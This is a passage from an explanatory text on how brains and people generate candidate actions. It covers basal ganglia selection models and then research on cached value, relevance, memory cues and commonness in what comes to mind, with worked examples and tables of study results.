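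Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, developed the idea further, and in 2001 the same researchers published a full computational model. A much simplified version of its central idea is

brake on action i = b + k × (sum of the inputs for all actions) − c × (input for action i)

where b is the resting brake, k is the strength of the widespread excitation and c is the strength of the direct pathway. The brake cannot fall below zero, and an action begins when its brake reaches zero. The input for an action measures how strongly the senses, the animal's needs and the expected reward favour it. In the full model, the globus pallidus also keeps the widespread excitation from growing out of control as more actions compete.

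In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues tested a version of the model in a robot while varying its simulated dopamine. The robot shows that such a circuit can choose among competing actions, but its designers had to define those actions in advance.

Experiments on mice have given this account mixed support. In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used light to switch on striatal neurons in one pathway at a time. Mice moved more when the direct pathway was active and froze more often when the indirect pathway was active. Many textbooks therefore describe the direct pathway as "go" and the indirect pathway as "stop".

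In 2013, Guohong Cui and colleagues recorded from the two pathways in moving mice. Both pathways became more active when a mouse started an action and were quieter when it was still. If one pathway simply started movement and the other stopped it, their activity should have alternated.

This finding counts against a simple go–stop scheme but not against selection. If the direct pathway releases one action while the indirect pathway suppresses its rivals, both pathways should be active when an action starts. The 2001 model also predicts joint activity, because it sends the input for each action to striatal neurons of both pathways. Cui and colleagues measured the combined activity of many neurons, so they could not tell which actions the active neurons favoured or suppressed. In 2017, Andreas Klaus and colleagues imaged individual striatal neurons and found that different actions involved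 different groups of neurons in both pathways, and that more similar actions involved more similar groups. These groups could help release the current action, suppress particular rivals or adjust how the animal performs the action.

A more serious difficulty is that monkeys could still choose the right movement when the main output of their basal ganglia was inactivated, and only moved less vigorously. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, who report this result, suggest that the cortex may choose where to reach, while the basal ganglia help to decide whether to reach, run away or do nothing. This explanation fits the results, but they have not tested it.

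### Which objects supply affordances

A kitchen contains hundreds of objects, and each one allows many movements. A person could lift, tap, turn or throw the kettle. If the brain prepared all of these movements, affordances would not shorten the list of candidate actions much. Attention reduces the number of objects that matter by strengthening the brain's response to some parts of the scene and weakening its response to the rest.

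Part of this selection happens without any decision about what to do. Bright, moving or unusual objects stand out from their surroundings, and the visual system can detect these contrasts across the whole scene at once. Option generation needs this kind of early sorting, which takes little effort. Needs and goals then influence what people notice, so a hungry person notices the bread.

The frontal eye fields help control where the eyes move. While a monkey searches a display, neurons there first respond to every conspicuous object, including irrelevant ones. Later, their activity reflects only the object the monkey has selected.

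Attention also makes the recordings harder to interpret. Some researchers regard parietal activity as a map of what stands out, and others regard it as a set of intended movements. Two peaks of activity may therefore mean the monkey is attending to two objects, without having started to plan a movement towards either. Leathers and Olson raised the same problem about value neurons in the parietal cortex.

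Experiments suggest that seeing an object can prepare people to act on it even when their task doesn't require that action. In 1998, Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people pictures of household objects and had them press a key with one hand if the object was upright and the other if it was upside down. People responded faster when the object's handle was on the same side as the responding hand, although the handle was irrelevant to the task. Critics reply that a handle may just draw attention to one side. Cisek and Kalaska mention more direct evidence from patients with frontal lobe damage, who often cannot suppress actions associated with distracting objects even while planning to do something else.

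### Innate responses as a ready-made list

The innate responses of the Pavlovian system are another source of candidates. Besides approach and withdrawal, they include freezing, fleeing and self-defence. The situation brings up only one or two of these responses, which keeps the list of candidates short.

In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed that a simple image can trigger such a response. They displayed an expanding dark disc, resembling an approaching bird of prey, on a screen above each mouse. Most of the mice fled to a shelter or froze, even though the disc had never harmed them.

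A mouse's two candidate responses to a threat, fleeing and freezing, may be innate, but which one it uses depends on where it is. Ruben Vale and colleagues found in 2017 that mice learned the position of a shelter after a brief visit and ran to it when a threat appeared. Without a shelter, they tended to freeze. Fleeing is much less useful when there is no refuge to run to.

The motor cortex may also contain some ready-made actions. Graziano and Aflalo proposed in 2007 that its regions specialize in natural actions such as bringing food to the mouth, climbing or defending the body. Cisek and Kalaska call the proposal controversial but note that this organization would help an animal that has to be ready to run while it picks a piece of fruit.

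A ready-made list of actions can get in the way when it contains the wrong one. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food cup moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached it. If the chick walked away from the cup, the cup caught up with it. The chicks kept chasing the food and largely failed to learn to walk away. Walking away was easy, but the sight of food prompted them to approach.

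### Two foods and a threat

A hungry mouse comes out of its burrow and sees a seed on the left and a berry on the right. Both stand out against the soil and attract the mouse's attention. The dorsal stream computes how to reach each one, and the two movements compete in the cortex, either together or one after the other. The ventral stream identifies the berry, which the mouse prefers, and the berry's value biases the competition towards running right.

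Suppose, following Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, that the basal ganglia choose between types of action. In the simplified formula, let the resting brake b be 2, the widespread excitation k be 0.5 and the strength of the direct pathway c be 2. These numbers and the inputs below are invented for illustration. At first only the berry supplies an input, so the brake on approaching it falls to zero and the mouse sets off. Then a dark shape begins to expand overhead:

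| Action | Input before | Brake before | Input after | Brake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the berry | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Freeze | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Flee to the burrow | 0 | 3.5 | 8 | 0 |

The mouse turns and runs. The berry's value and its input of 3 haven't changed, but the inputs for freezing and fleeing have raised the brake on every action, and only fleeing has enough input to overcome it. The layout of the ground again supplies the route back to the burrow, and the cortex can adjust that route while the mouse is running. In a real mouse, midbrain circuits can also start an escape on their own.

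The mouse considered at most four actions, two supplied by the food and two by instinct. Nothing gave digging, grooming or climbing a stalk enough input to compete, so the mouse did not need to rule them out. It also may not have calculated an expected subjective value for fleeing, because a large dark shape can provide a strong input without any estimate of the probability of being eaten.

### Actions that nothing in view suggests

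Cisek and Pastor-Bernier limit their account to choices between concrete actions in real time, such as which way to run from a predator. They say nobody would explain a banker's choice between two investments as a competition between signing one dotted line and signing another. The two signatures are almost the same movement, and the banker may have thought of both investments before any papers were on the desk.

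They suggest that the idea of an affordance could extend to such cases. Someone who knows how savings work may see a deposit as an opportunity to buy a house later, much as a monkey sees a branch as something to grasp. Rival plans like this might compete in more recently expanded parts of the frontal lobes. But a bank does not look like a house, so the opportunity exists for the saver only because of what she has learned.

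Many everyday candidates are not prompted by any object in view. The cook can think of risotto while the rice is in a closed cupboard, or before she has bought any. A traveller waiting for the next train can decide to phone a friend who lives nearby, though nothing on the platform is connected with him. To consider either action, a person has to draw on memory.

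## Candidates proposed by past reward

A cook thinking about dinner has stored in memory how much she enjoyed the dishes she has made before. Morris and colleagues propose that people use such stored, or cached, values to form the consideration set. Actions with high cached values are more likely to come to mind, and people work out context-specific values only for the few that do. If so, choosing which actions to evaluate is not circular, because the first valuation is a quick look-up of a stored value.

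In this proposal, the habitual and goal-directed systems cooperate, whereas in Daw and colleagues' theory they compete for control. A cook who makes pasta every night may seem to act without thinking, but she could be weighing up the same three dishes each evening because those are the ones she thinks of out of habit.

### How the proposal works

Morris and colleagues describe a chooser who faces N possible actions and makes a decision in three steps:

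1. She calls K of the N actions to mind, each with a probability proportional to its cached value.
2. She works out the context-specific value of each of these K actions.
3. She chooses one of them, with a probability proportional to its context-specific value.

Suppose the cook knows four dishes, with cached values of 8 for steak, 6 for pasta, 4 for curry and 2 for lentil soup. The values add up to 20, so steak has a 40% chance of coming to mind first and soup has a 10% chance. If she thinks of two different dishes, soup has about a 23% chance of being one of them. Tonight's guest is a vegetarian who loves lentils, which makes soup the best choice and steak the worst. If steak and pasta come to mind, she will make pasta, which is the better of the two, but she will miss the best dish because she didn't consider soup.

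Morris and colleagues claim only that cached value influences what comes to mind and that context-specific value influences the choice. They do not insist on these exact probabilities, and they used a simpler rule in their own simulation, where the chooser takes the K actions with the highest cached values and picks the best of them.

### The trade-off between thinking and acting

The simulation tests how well this way of deciding works. A simulated chooser has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out one context-specific value takes 1 unit, performing an action takes 25, and looking up cached values takes no time. A chooser who evaluates every action can make only one decision, because 1,000 + 25 = 1,025. A chooser who relies on cached values alone can make 1,025 / 25 = 41 decisions, though many of them will be poor. A chooser who evaluates K actions each time needs K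 + 25 units per decision.

The best K depends on how well cached values predict context-specific ones. The table below shows the trade-off when the correlation between them is 0.5. An average action earns 0, and one unit of reward is one standard deviation of action value. The rewards are approximations from the simulation's assumptions, and Morris and colleagues do not report them in this form.

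| Actions evaluated (K) | Time per decision | Decisions within the budget | Average reward per decision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cached value only) | 25 | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| 2 | 27 | 37 | 2.04 | 75 |
| 5 | 30 | 34 | 2.45 | 83 |
| 12 | 37 | 27 | 2.73 | 74 |
| 40 | 65 | 15 | 2.99 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

Evaluating more actions always improves the average decision, but by less and less, and it takes longer. How the chooser picks candidates also matters. A chooser who evaluated five random actions would earn only about 40 in total, less than half as much as one who evaluated the five with the highest cached values.

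In Morris and colleagues' simulation, the best K was between 2 and 12 whenever the two kinds of value were imperfectly correlated. If the correlation is perfect, the chooser should act on cached value alone, because evaluation takes time without improving the choice. The chooser should also skip evaluation when actions are quick to perform and the correlation is fairly high, because making many decisions compensates for their mediocre quality. With only 20 possible actions that each take 100 time units to perform, evaluating all of them is almost as good as making a short list.

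These results depend on the assumption that the chooser can instantly find the highest cached values among 1,000 actions. If each look-up took even a tenth of a unit, one pass through the list would take 100 units, four times as long as performing an action. The brain might avoid this delay by comparing many cached values at once, but the simulation assumes that ability. It also gives the chooser perfectly learned cached values and leaves out decisions people make once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college.

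### Dinner after dental surgery

*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2021, reports nine experiments with 3,972 participants after exclusions. To tell the two kinds of value apart, Morris and colleagues adapted the devaluation test, in which a sudden change makes a normally good action bad.

In Study 1, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and, for one night, had to avoid foods that were moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook and then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. They rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and again for how good it would be that night. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

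People generally liked most of the foods that came to mind, with 66% scoring above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. Many were unsuitable for the occasion, with 49% scoring above the midpoint for that night and 33% below. The foods people finally chose suited the restrictions much better, with 85% scoring above the midpoint for that night and 3% below.

In Study 2, 90 people decided what to cook for a friend on crutches who was allergic to seeds and disliked chewy or moist food. The participants would not eat any of it themselves, but they still tended to think of foods they liked. Study 3 repeated Study 1 with 105 people and added a question about how often they ate each food.

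The table gives standardized effects, which put the two ratings on the same scale. A larger number means a stronger effect within one analysis, but the two pairs of columns cannot be compared with each other because the effects on coming to mind and on choice come from different statistical models.

| Study | Coming to mind: general value | Coming to mind: value that night | Choice: general value | Choice: value that night |
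|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own dinner | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.32 | 5.1 |
| 2. Friend's dinner | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.3 |
| 3. Own dinner, with frequency | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 7.7 |

A food's general value affected whether it came to mind much more than its suitability did, but suitability had the stronger effect on which food people chose. Suitability still had some effect on what came to mind, which suggests that people could also search their memories for foods that were soft or dry.

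The evidence about choice is a little less clear than the table suggests, and the dinner studies don't rule out that past value also has some influence on the final choice. None of the effects of general value on choice was statistically significant, but in Study 3 the effect of suitability also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). Morris and colleagues' Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without an effect fit the data, favoured keeping general value in the model of choice in Studies 2 and 3.

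### The foods that nobody listed

The effects on what came to mind also rest on an assumption, because the researchers could not know which foods each person had failed to think of. They could measure how many of the listed foods were well liked. They wanted to know something else, which is how likely a well-liked food was to be listed. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(comes to mind | liked) = P(liked | comes to mind) × P(comes to mind) / P(liked)

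P(liked), the share of the foods a person could have thought of that she likes, is unknown. Morris and colleagues assumed that foods of above-average and below-average value are equally common. Suppose someone likes 80% of the dishes on her list. If she likes half of all the dishes she could cook, a liked dish is four times as likely to come to mind as a disliked one. If she likes 80% of them, liking a dish makes no difference to whether it comes to mind. People probably learn to cook mostly what they enjoy, so not knowing P(liked) is a serious gap in the dinner studies.

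The lists could also be wrong, since people wrote them from memory after choosing. Morris and colleagues preferred this to asking people to think aloud, which might have changed how they decided. In a pilot study with 599 people, participants reported considering 3.7 foods on average, and those with 25 seconds to decide reported about 0.7 more than those with 5 seconds. This shows that people report more options when they have more time to think, as expected, but not that their lists are complete. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, a 2025 paper on choices such as which film to watch, notes that surprisingly little research has directly tested people's awareness of the mental processes behind such choices.

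### Months of the year

Studies 4 to 6 avoid the problem of unlisted options by using the twelve months of the year. In the first stage, each month was worth a different number of points (1 to 12 in Studies 4 and 5), assigned at random for each participant. On each of 132 trials, a participant saw two months, chose one and learned what both were worth. The points counted towards a cash bonus.

The second stage had nothing to do with the points, and the researchers told participants so. Participants had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and were paid according to that letter, from 1 cent for an A to 26 cents for a Z. May was the best answer, at 25 cents, and February the worst, at 2 cents. Participants then saw each month in turn and said whether it had come to mind while they were deciding.

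Months that had earned more points came to mind more often, although the points were now irrelevant. The standardized effects were 0.23, 0.15 and 0.28 in the three studies. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter had a large effect on whether people chose it, while its points had no detectable effect. With the studies combined, each step up in third-letter rank among a person's candidates multiplied a month's odds of being chosen by about ten.

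This is better evidence than the dinner studies provide, because random assignment rules out other reasons high-value months might come to mind, such as a person's birthday. But the effect of past value is small. In the model for Study 4, the odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a month worth 12 points as for a month worth 1 point. If the 1-point month came to mind half the time, the 12-point month would come to mind about 59% of the time. The same calculation for Study 5 gives about 56%.

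The results were also close to the usual threshold for significance, with p values of 0.011, 0.023 and 0.043. The second comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Morris and colleagues had registered that test in advance, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.046. The combined data from 1,023 people are more convincing, with p below 0.001.

The points may have influenced the reports. Someone who saw AUGUST on the screen and remembered that it was worth 12 points might have been more inclined to say that it had come to mind. The experiments do not separate this bias from a real effect on option generation.

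Calendar order, as well as value, influenced which months people thought of. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, reanalysed data from the months task and found that 14% of participants went through the months in strict calendar order. January came first for 31%, against the 8% expected by chance. Participants were also more likely to stop after thinking of a good answer, which suggests that people do not fix K in advance. The reanalysis is not an independent replication, because it used the original project's data and Cushman is an author of both papers.

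The very worst months came to mind more often than those just above them, but the best months came to mind most often, so a plot of the probability of coming to mind against past value looks like a check mark. Extreme items may be easier to remember, but in Studies 4 and 5 the effect of value remained when the researchers left out the best and worst months.

### Gains and losses

The months with high values in these studies were also the ones furthest from zero. People may therefore have thought of them because their consequences were large, whether good or bad, and not because their values were high. To test this, Morris and colleagues ran Study 7, by far the largest, with 1,787 participants after exclusions. Half of them learned months that earned 1 to 12 points. The other half began with 2,000 points and learned months that lost them 1 to 12 points, so the best month was the one that lost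 the fewest.

In the loss condition, people should favour the cheapest months if they think of good options, and the most expensive months if they think of options with large consequences. Averaged over both conditions, better months came to mind more often, with a standardized effect of 0.09. The effect was statistically significant for gains (0.15) but indistinguishable from zero for losses (0.03).

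The people who faced losses had learned the values as well as those who faced gains, choosing the better month on 88% of training trials compared with 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that value and extremeness may both affect what comes to mind, and cancel each other out when the worst options are also the most extreme. They also suggest that only values learned from gains might have this effect, since the brain learns about rewards and punishments partly through different pathways.

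The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Nor does it establish that gains and losses differ, since the test of the difference gave a one-tailed p of 0.09. The evidence for past value as a source of candidates comes from rewards, so it would be unsafe to assume that people short-list the least bad option in the same way when every option is unpleasant, as in a choice between medical treatments.

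### Thinking of the worst option

In Studies 8 and 9, the options that were best in general were the worst for the task. The 387 people in Study 8 imagined that someone had offered to cook them dinner. Half named the meal they would most want, and the other half named the meal they would least want. Everyone then listed and rated the foods that had come to mind.

People asked for a meal they wouldn't want often thought of foods they liked. They were more than six times as likely to do this as people asked for a favourite meal were to think of foods they disliked. Among people asked for the worst meal, 76% picked the worst of their candidates, and 73% of those asked for the best picked the best, so confusion about the question does not explain the difference.

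Morris and colleagues take this as evidence against a simpler explanation, that value is one more feature people can use to search their memories. A car buyer can search for cars above $20,000 as easily as for cars below that price. If value worked like price, people should find it as easy to think of bad meals as good ones. But the result has the same weakness as the earlier dinner studies, because people may know more meals they like than meals they dislike.

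Study 9 removed that weakness by using the months again. The points for each month now varied around an average, and participants had to name either the best or the worst month from the training. Good months came to mind more when participants searched for the worst month than bad months did when they searched for the best, with a standardized effect of 0.57 across 395 people.

This figure combines two rounds of data collection. The effect was 1.2 (p = 0.00004) in the first round, with 135 people, and 0.25 (p = 0.18, not significant) in the second, with 260 people. Morris and colleagues estimate that a sample the size of the second would detect an effect as large as the combined one only 60% of the time, so the nonsignificant result is not very surprising. They still call the combined result preliminary. The evidence that people cannot easily reverse their tendency to think of good options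 therefore consists of one strong result with a possible confound and one unconfounded result that needs repeating.

### Value or frequency

People usually choose what they like, so a food with a high cached value is also one they have chosen many times. Perhaps the repetition, rather than the value, brings it to mind. Some theorists, including Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, have argued that habits can form from repeating an action, without any stored value.

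In Study 3, how much people liked a food correlated at 0.58 with how often they ate it, which was low enough to estimate the two effects separately. The standardized effect on a food coming to mind was 0.34 for liking and 0.12 for frequency. Both effects were significant, and the effect of liking was significantly larger. However, the comparison relies on people's own ratings, and people may know how much they like a food better than how often they eat it. Errors in the frequency ratings would make frequency look less important than it is.

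Study 6 directly manipulated how often people chose each month. Six of the months were each worth 8 points. Three of them usually appeared next to a worse month, so people chose them 13.1 times on average. The other three usually appeared next to a better month, and people chose them 6.3 times. Participants saw all six equally often. In the second stage, the months that people had chosen more often were not significantly more likely to come to mind (p = 0.29).

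The Bayes factor favoured no effect of frequency by about 26 to 1, but the estimate was imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a slight negative effect to a 40% increase in the odds of coming to mind, which is about as large as the difference between the lowest-value and highest-value months. The test also involved only a few extra choices in one session, far less repetition than eating the same breakfast for years.

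Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns tendencies to act instead of values. On this view, a month in this study that was usually the right choice should have acquired a stronger tendency than an equally valuable month that was usually the wrong one. If such tendencies determined what comes to mind, the months chosen more often should have come to mind more readily. The study found no clear sign of this, but it was not precise enough to rule it out.

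Frequency has a more prominent place in a theory of how people save mental effort. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, start from the idea that it is costly to fit each action to the situation. They measure this cost by how much information a person's actions carry about the situation. Someone who does the same thing everywhere pays nothing, while someone who responds to six equally common situations with six different actions uses log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. For a person with a limited capacity, the best probability of taking action a in situation s is

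π(a | s) ∝ P(a) × e^(βQ(s, a))

where P(a) is how often she takes the action across all situations, Q(s, a) is its value in this one, and β rises with the capacity she uses.

Suppose she makes pasta on 75% of evenings and risotto on 25%, and that tonight pasta is worth 1 and risotto 2. If those frequencies stay fixed and β is 0, she ignores tonight's values and makes pasta with 75% probability. That probability falls to about 65% when β is 0.5 and about 29% when β is 2. So frequency matters most when she puts little effort into the decision. In this theory, P(a) affects the final choice, whereas Morris and colleagues tested whether frequency affects what comes to mind.

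Liu and Gershman then used simulations to test when it helps to draw candidates according to their average value across situations. In one, a chooser faced 16 situations and 32 actions with random rewards. Favouring generally good actions helped when the chooser considered only a few of them and adapted little to the situation. The advantage shrank as the chooser adapted more, and it disappeared when the chooser tried to correct for having drawn good actions too often, which made its decisions worse. This qualifies the earlier simulation, because whether the same short list is useful depends on what happens after it is made.

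They also ran an experiment in which people saw one of six images and pressed one of seven keys. Each image had its own best key, and the seventh key always gave a small reward. With less time to respond, people used fewer different keys and pressed the seventh more often. This fits a preference for generally good actions under time pressure. But the experiment recorded only which keys people pressed, so it cannot show whether they failed to think of the others or considered and rejected them.

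### Relevant features instead of value

When asked to name a crime, most people think of murder before jaywalking, even though jaywalking is much less bad. Mills and Phillips (2022) use this example in *What comes to mind?* to argue that value is a special case of a broader principle. In their account, people represent the members of a category by certain features, and the features most relevant to the category determine which members come to mind. Tasty dinners come to mind because taste is relevant to dinner. Phillips also coauthored the cached-value proposal.

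In a test of this idea, 123 people listed members of familiar categories such as zoo animals, jobs, sports and chain restaurants. The analysis covered seven of these categories. Other participants compared pairs of items to show which features people notice, and a third group rated how well each feature described each item. Striking zoo animals came to mind more often, and quiet ones less often. Some of the features that predicted what came to mind, such as being active by day, had little to do with value, and others, such as being dangerous, were undesirable.

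The researchers measured relevance separately by giving 300 people 30 seconds at a time to list items from a category that had a particular feature. Each answer added 1 divided by the number of seconds it took, so answers after 2, 4 and 5 seconds scored 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95. A high score meant people could easily think about the category in terms of that feature. Features with higher scores also better predicted what came to mind, with a correlation of 0.61 across all seven categories. Within individual categories, the correlation ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

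This account explains the crimes better than cached value does, and it offers another reading of Study 8. On that reading, people asked for the worst dinner still think about food in terms of how much they like it, so liked foods keep coming to mind. But relevance alone does not explain why liked foods come to mind more than disliked ones. The analysis used only the size of each correlation, not its direction, so it shows which features matter but not which end of each feature people favour.

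Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, propose that people call things to mind according to how useful considering them is likely to be. This brings the account much closer to the one it was meant to replace, because past usefulness is a kind of stored value. However, the value is attached to thinking of an item rather than choosing it. For example, thinking of murder is useful when discussing crime, even if no one values murder itself.

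In one of their experiments, described in Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), participants imagined taking children who were afraid of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Participants first thought of large, striking and dangerous animals, then settled on something cute. As in the dental surgery study, they thought of habitual candidates first and then made a choice that suited the occasion. The result does not favour either account, because large and striking animals are also the ones that most visitors have enjoyed seeing.

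The months experiments are harder to explain by features alone, because the researchers assigned points to the months at random. On the relevance account, though, 132 trials of training could have made points a relevant feature of the months. In 2022, Mills and Phillips suggested a more direct test, in which people would learn about an unfamiliar category while the experimenter controlled which features were useful to know. If the useful features later determined what came to mind, even when they were unrelated to how good an item was, relevance would explain a result that cached value cannot.

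## The part played by memory, likelihood and moral norms

A traveller with an hour to wait may think of phoning a friend who lives near the station, even if she has never done so. She has no stored value for making that call from a platform. The idea comes from memory because something about her situation reminds her of the friend.

### How one idea leads to another

Psychologists usually describe recall as a search guided by cues. A cue is anything now in mind, such as a place, a goal or another memory, and each item in memory has a stronger or weaker link to it. In 1981, Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin proposed that when several cues act together, their strengths multiply. In a simplified form with two cues,

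P(i comes to mind) = S₁(i) × S₂(i) / Σ S₁(k) × S₂(k)

where S₁(i) and S₂(i) are the strengths of item i's links to the two cues and Σ adds up the products for all the items k in memory.

Suppose the traveller's two cues are her spare hour and the town she is in, and she has only three relevant actions in memory. The strengths are invented.

| Action | Link to "an hour to spare" | Link to "this town" | Chance with the first cue alone | Chance with both cues |
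|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a book | 6 | 1 | 43% | 18% |
| Have a coffee | 5 | 2 | 36% | 29% |
| Phone the friend | 3 | 6 | 21% | 53% |

Once an action comes to mind, it becomes a cue itself, so her first idea affects which ones follow. Thinking of coffee may lead her to think of a café and then of lunch, while thinking of the friend may remind her of someone else in town.

When people name as many animals as they can in three minutes, they tend to name several related animals, such as pets, and then move to another group. In 2012, Thomas Hills and colleagues compared this to an animal leaving a berry bush when berries become slower to find. Joshua Abbott and colleagues later showed that a random walk through a network of associations can produce the same pattern, so people may not need to decide when to switch.

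Finding candidate actions by association takes little computation because the brain doesn't have to estimate how good each action is. But it works well only if experience has linked situations to actions that suit them, which should be more common among experts.

### The first option that comes to mind

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. In about 80% of 156 decisions, the commanders recognized the type of situation and thought of a suitable action. Klein had expected them to compare a few options, but they compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of decisions. Typically, a commander imagined carrying out the first action, did it if he saw no problem, and otherwise changed it or thought of another. This is a form of satisficing. Because the commanders described their decisions afterwards,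 they may have forgotten options they had rejected quickly.

Klein and three colleagues tested the idea more directly in 1995. They asked chess players of two skill levels to think aloud while choosing moves in difficult positions, then judged the moves using grandmasters' ratings. The first moves that players considered were much better than random legal moves.

In *Take The First*, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) studied the same question in handball. They showed 85 young players video scenes that froze when the player with the ball had to act. Each participant named the first action that came to mind, then as many others as he could, and finally the best one. Players usually named only two or three actions. Coaches tended to rate the earlier options higher than the later ones. In about 40% of cases, players chose a different action from their first as the best, and on average this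 made their choices worse.

Johnson and Raab use association to explain why later options are worse. The scene first brings to mind the action most strongly associated with it. Each new option then resembles the one before, so the options gradually become less suited to the scene. The player may search by location, thinking of several passes to the left, or by function, thinking of several ways to shoot.

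These results seem to conflict with Morris and colleagues' simulation, in which evaluating more candidates always improved the average decision. Whether more candidates help depends on how well the chooser can evaluate them. Suppose that a player's first option is good 70% of the time, his second 50% and his third 30%, each independently of the others. If he can always recognize a good option, generating all three raises his chance of making a good choice from 70% to about 90%. If he cannot tell them apart and picks one at random, his chance falls to 50%. A player with seconds to act is probably somewhere between these two cases.

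Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players of several skill levels for two years and used eye tracking to study how they searched. In a later experiment with 54 players, reported in *When to blink and when to think*, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive than the other players, so skill may explain some of the difference, and telling beginners to trust their intuition would not necessarily improve their choices.

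The first option is a worse guide for people with less skill. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) compared chess players' quick choices with those they made after considering further moves, and found that weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, where the immediate consequences of a move matter most. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argued that people should trust intuition only when they have had long practice and clear feedback in an environment with stable patterns. A fire commander quickly sees whether the water is working, whereas someone choosing a career gets little practice and waits years for the result.

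A familiar idea can also make a better one harder for an expert to find. In 2008, Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to win and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

### What is common and what is good

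Psychologists have also asked which possibilities come to mind when people have no problem to solve. In *What Comes to Mind? A Mix of What's Likely and What's Good* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues tested whether people think of what is common, what is good or a combination of the two. They published a fuller account in *Cognition* in 2020.

In the first experiment, 100 people saw phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day" and entered the first number that came to mind, preferably within five seconds. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. Each person saw 20 of the 40 topics. The table shows the mean answers for five topics.

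| Topic | Average | Ideal | First to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.17 | 2.41 | 5.91 |
| Lies told a week | 9.57 | 1.17 | 8.44 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 4.00 | 5.58 | 6.33 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables a month | 40.00 | 94.96 | 39.16 |

The number that came to mind lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 topics, about twice as many as the researchers expected by chance. The average had more influence than the ideal. In their statistical model, doubling the average raised the number that came to mind by about 70%, and doubling the ideal raised it by about 13%, with the other held constant in each case.

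The second experiment tested how people combine the two. Bear and colleagues told 400 people about an invented hobby called flubbing. Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. More flubbing was healthier for some participants and less healthy for others. The amounts clustered either around 45 minutes or around both 35 and 75. Afterwards, participants gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. These answers averaged 60 minutes when more flubbing was healthier and 34 when it was less healthy.

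The researchers compared two ways of combining the information. In one, how common an amount is and how good it is each add to its chance of coming to mind. In the other, they multiply:

P(x) ∝ common(x) × good(x) + C

where C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. The multiplying model fit much better, even though the adding model had two more adjustable numbers. In the best-fitting version, 75 minutes counted as about ten times as good as 35 when flubbing was healthy, so people should have thought of 75 far more often even when both amounts were equally common.

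A dinner example shows what difference this makes. The scores are invented, and each chance is the dish's share of the total.

| Dish | How common | How good | Chance if scores add | Chance if scores multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% | 29% |
| Pasta | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 57% |
| Lobster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 30% | 14% |

If the scores add, the three dishes are almost equally likely to come to mind. If they multiply, being very common or very good alone is not enough, and pasta is much more likely to come to mind than the other two. The memory model would also predict multiplication if commonness and goodness worked like two cues. Here, "how common" means how often people eat the dish, not the probability of an outcome, which is used in the formula for expected subjective value.

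Health information might have influenced people just because it was extra information. To test this, Bear and colleagues ran another experiment with 101 people, half of whom learned the altitude at which people flubbed instead of how healthy it was. Health had more influence than altitude, but the evidence was not strong (p = 0.038). The experiments also asked participants for an amount rather than an action they might take, so they are only indirect evidence about how people come up with options when making a choice.

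Whether an option comes to mind may depend more on how often people encounter it than on how often they choose it. In Morris and colleagues' Study 6, participants saw all the months equally often, and choosing a month more often did not clearly make it come to mind more. Commonness did have an effect in the flubbing experiment, where participants saw some amounts more than others.

If the two scores multiply, an uncommon option that comes to mind anyway is probably one the person values highly. Acierno, Kennedy and colleagues asked in *Inverse option generation* whether ordinary people make this inference. For example, a listener might try to work out what someone likes after hearing her suggest pizza, burritos or penne alfredo for a dinner with vegetarian guests. PhilLab, Jonathan Phillips' research group at Dartmouth, reports that people can infer what someone values from the options that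 come to her mind, even if she does not choose them.

Commonness may be one of the features that guide memory in Mills and Phillips's account. They placed 63 zoo animals, for example, in a space of 30 features, including how large, cute and dangerous each was. They connect their results with an older finding that the category members people think of first are also those they judge most typical. In 2023, they found that features also predicted what came to mind in ad hoc categories, which people make up for the occasion, and that people could only partly control the process.

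### Immoral acts

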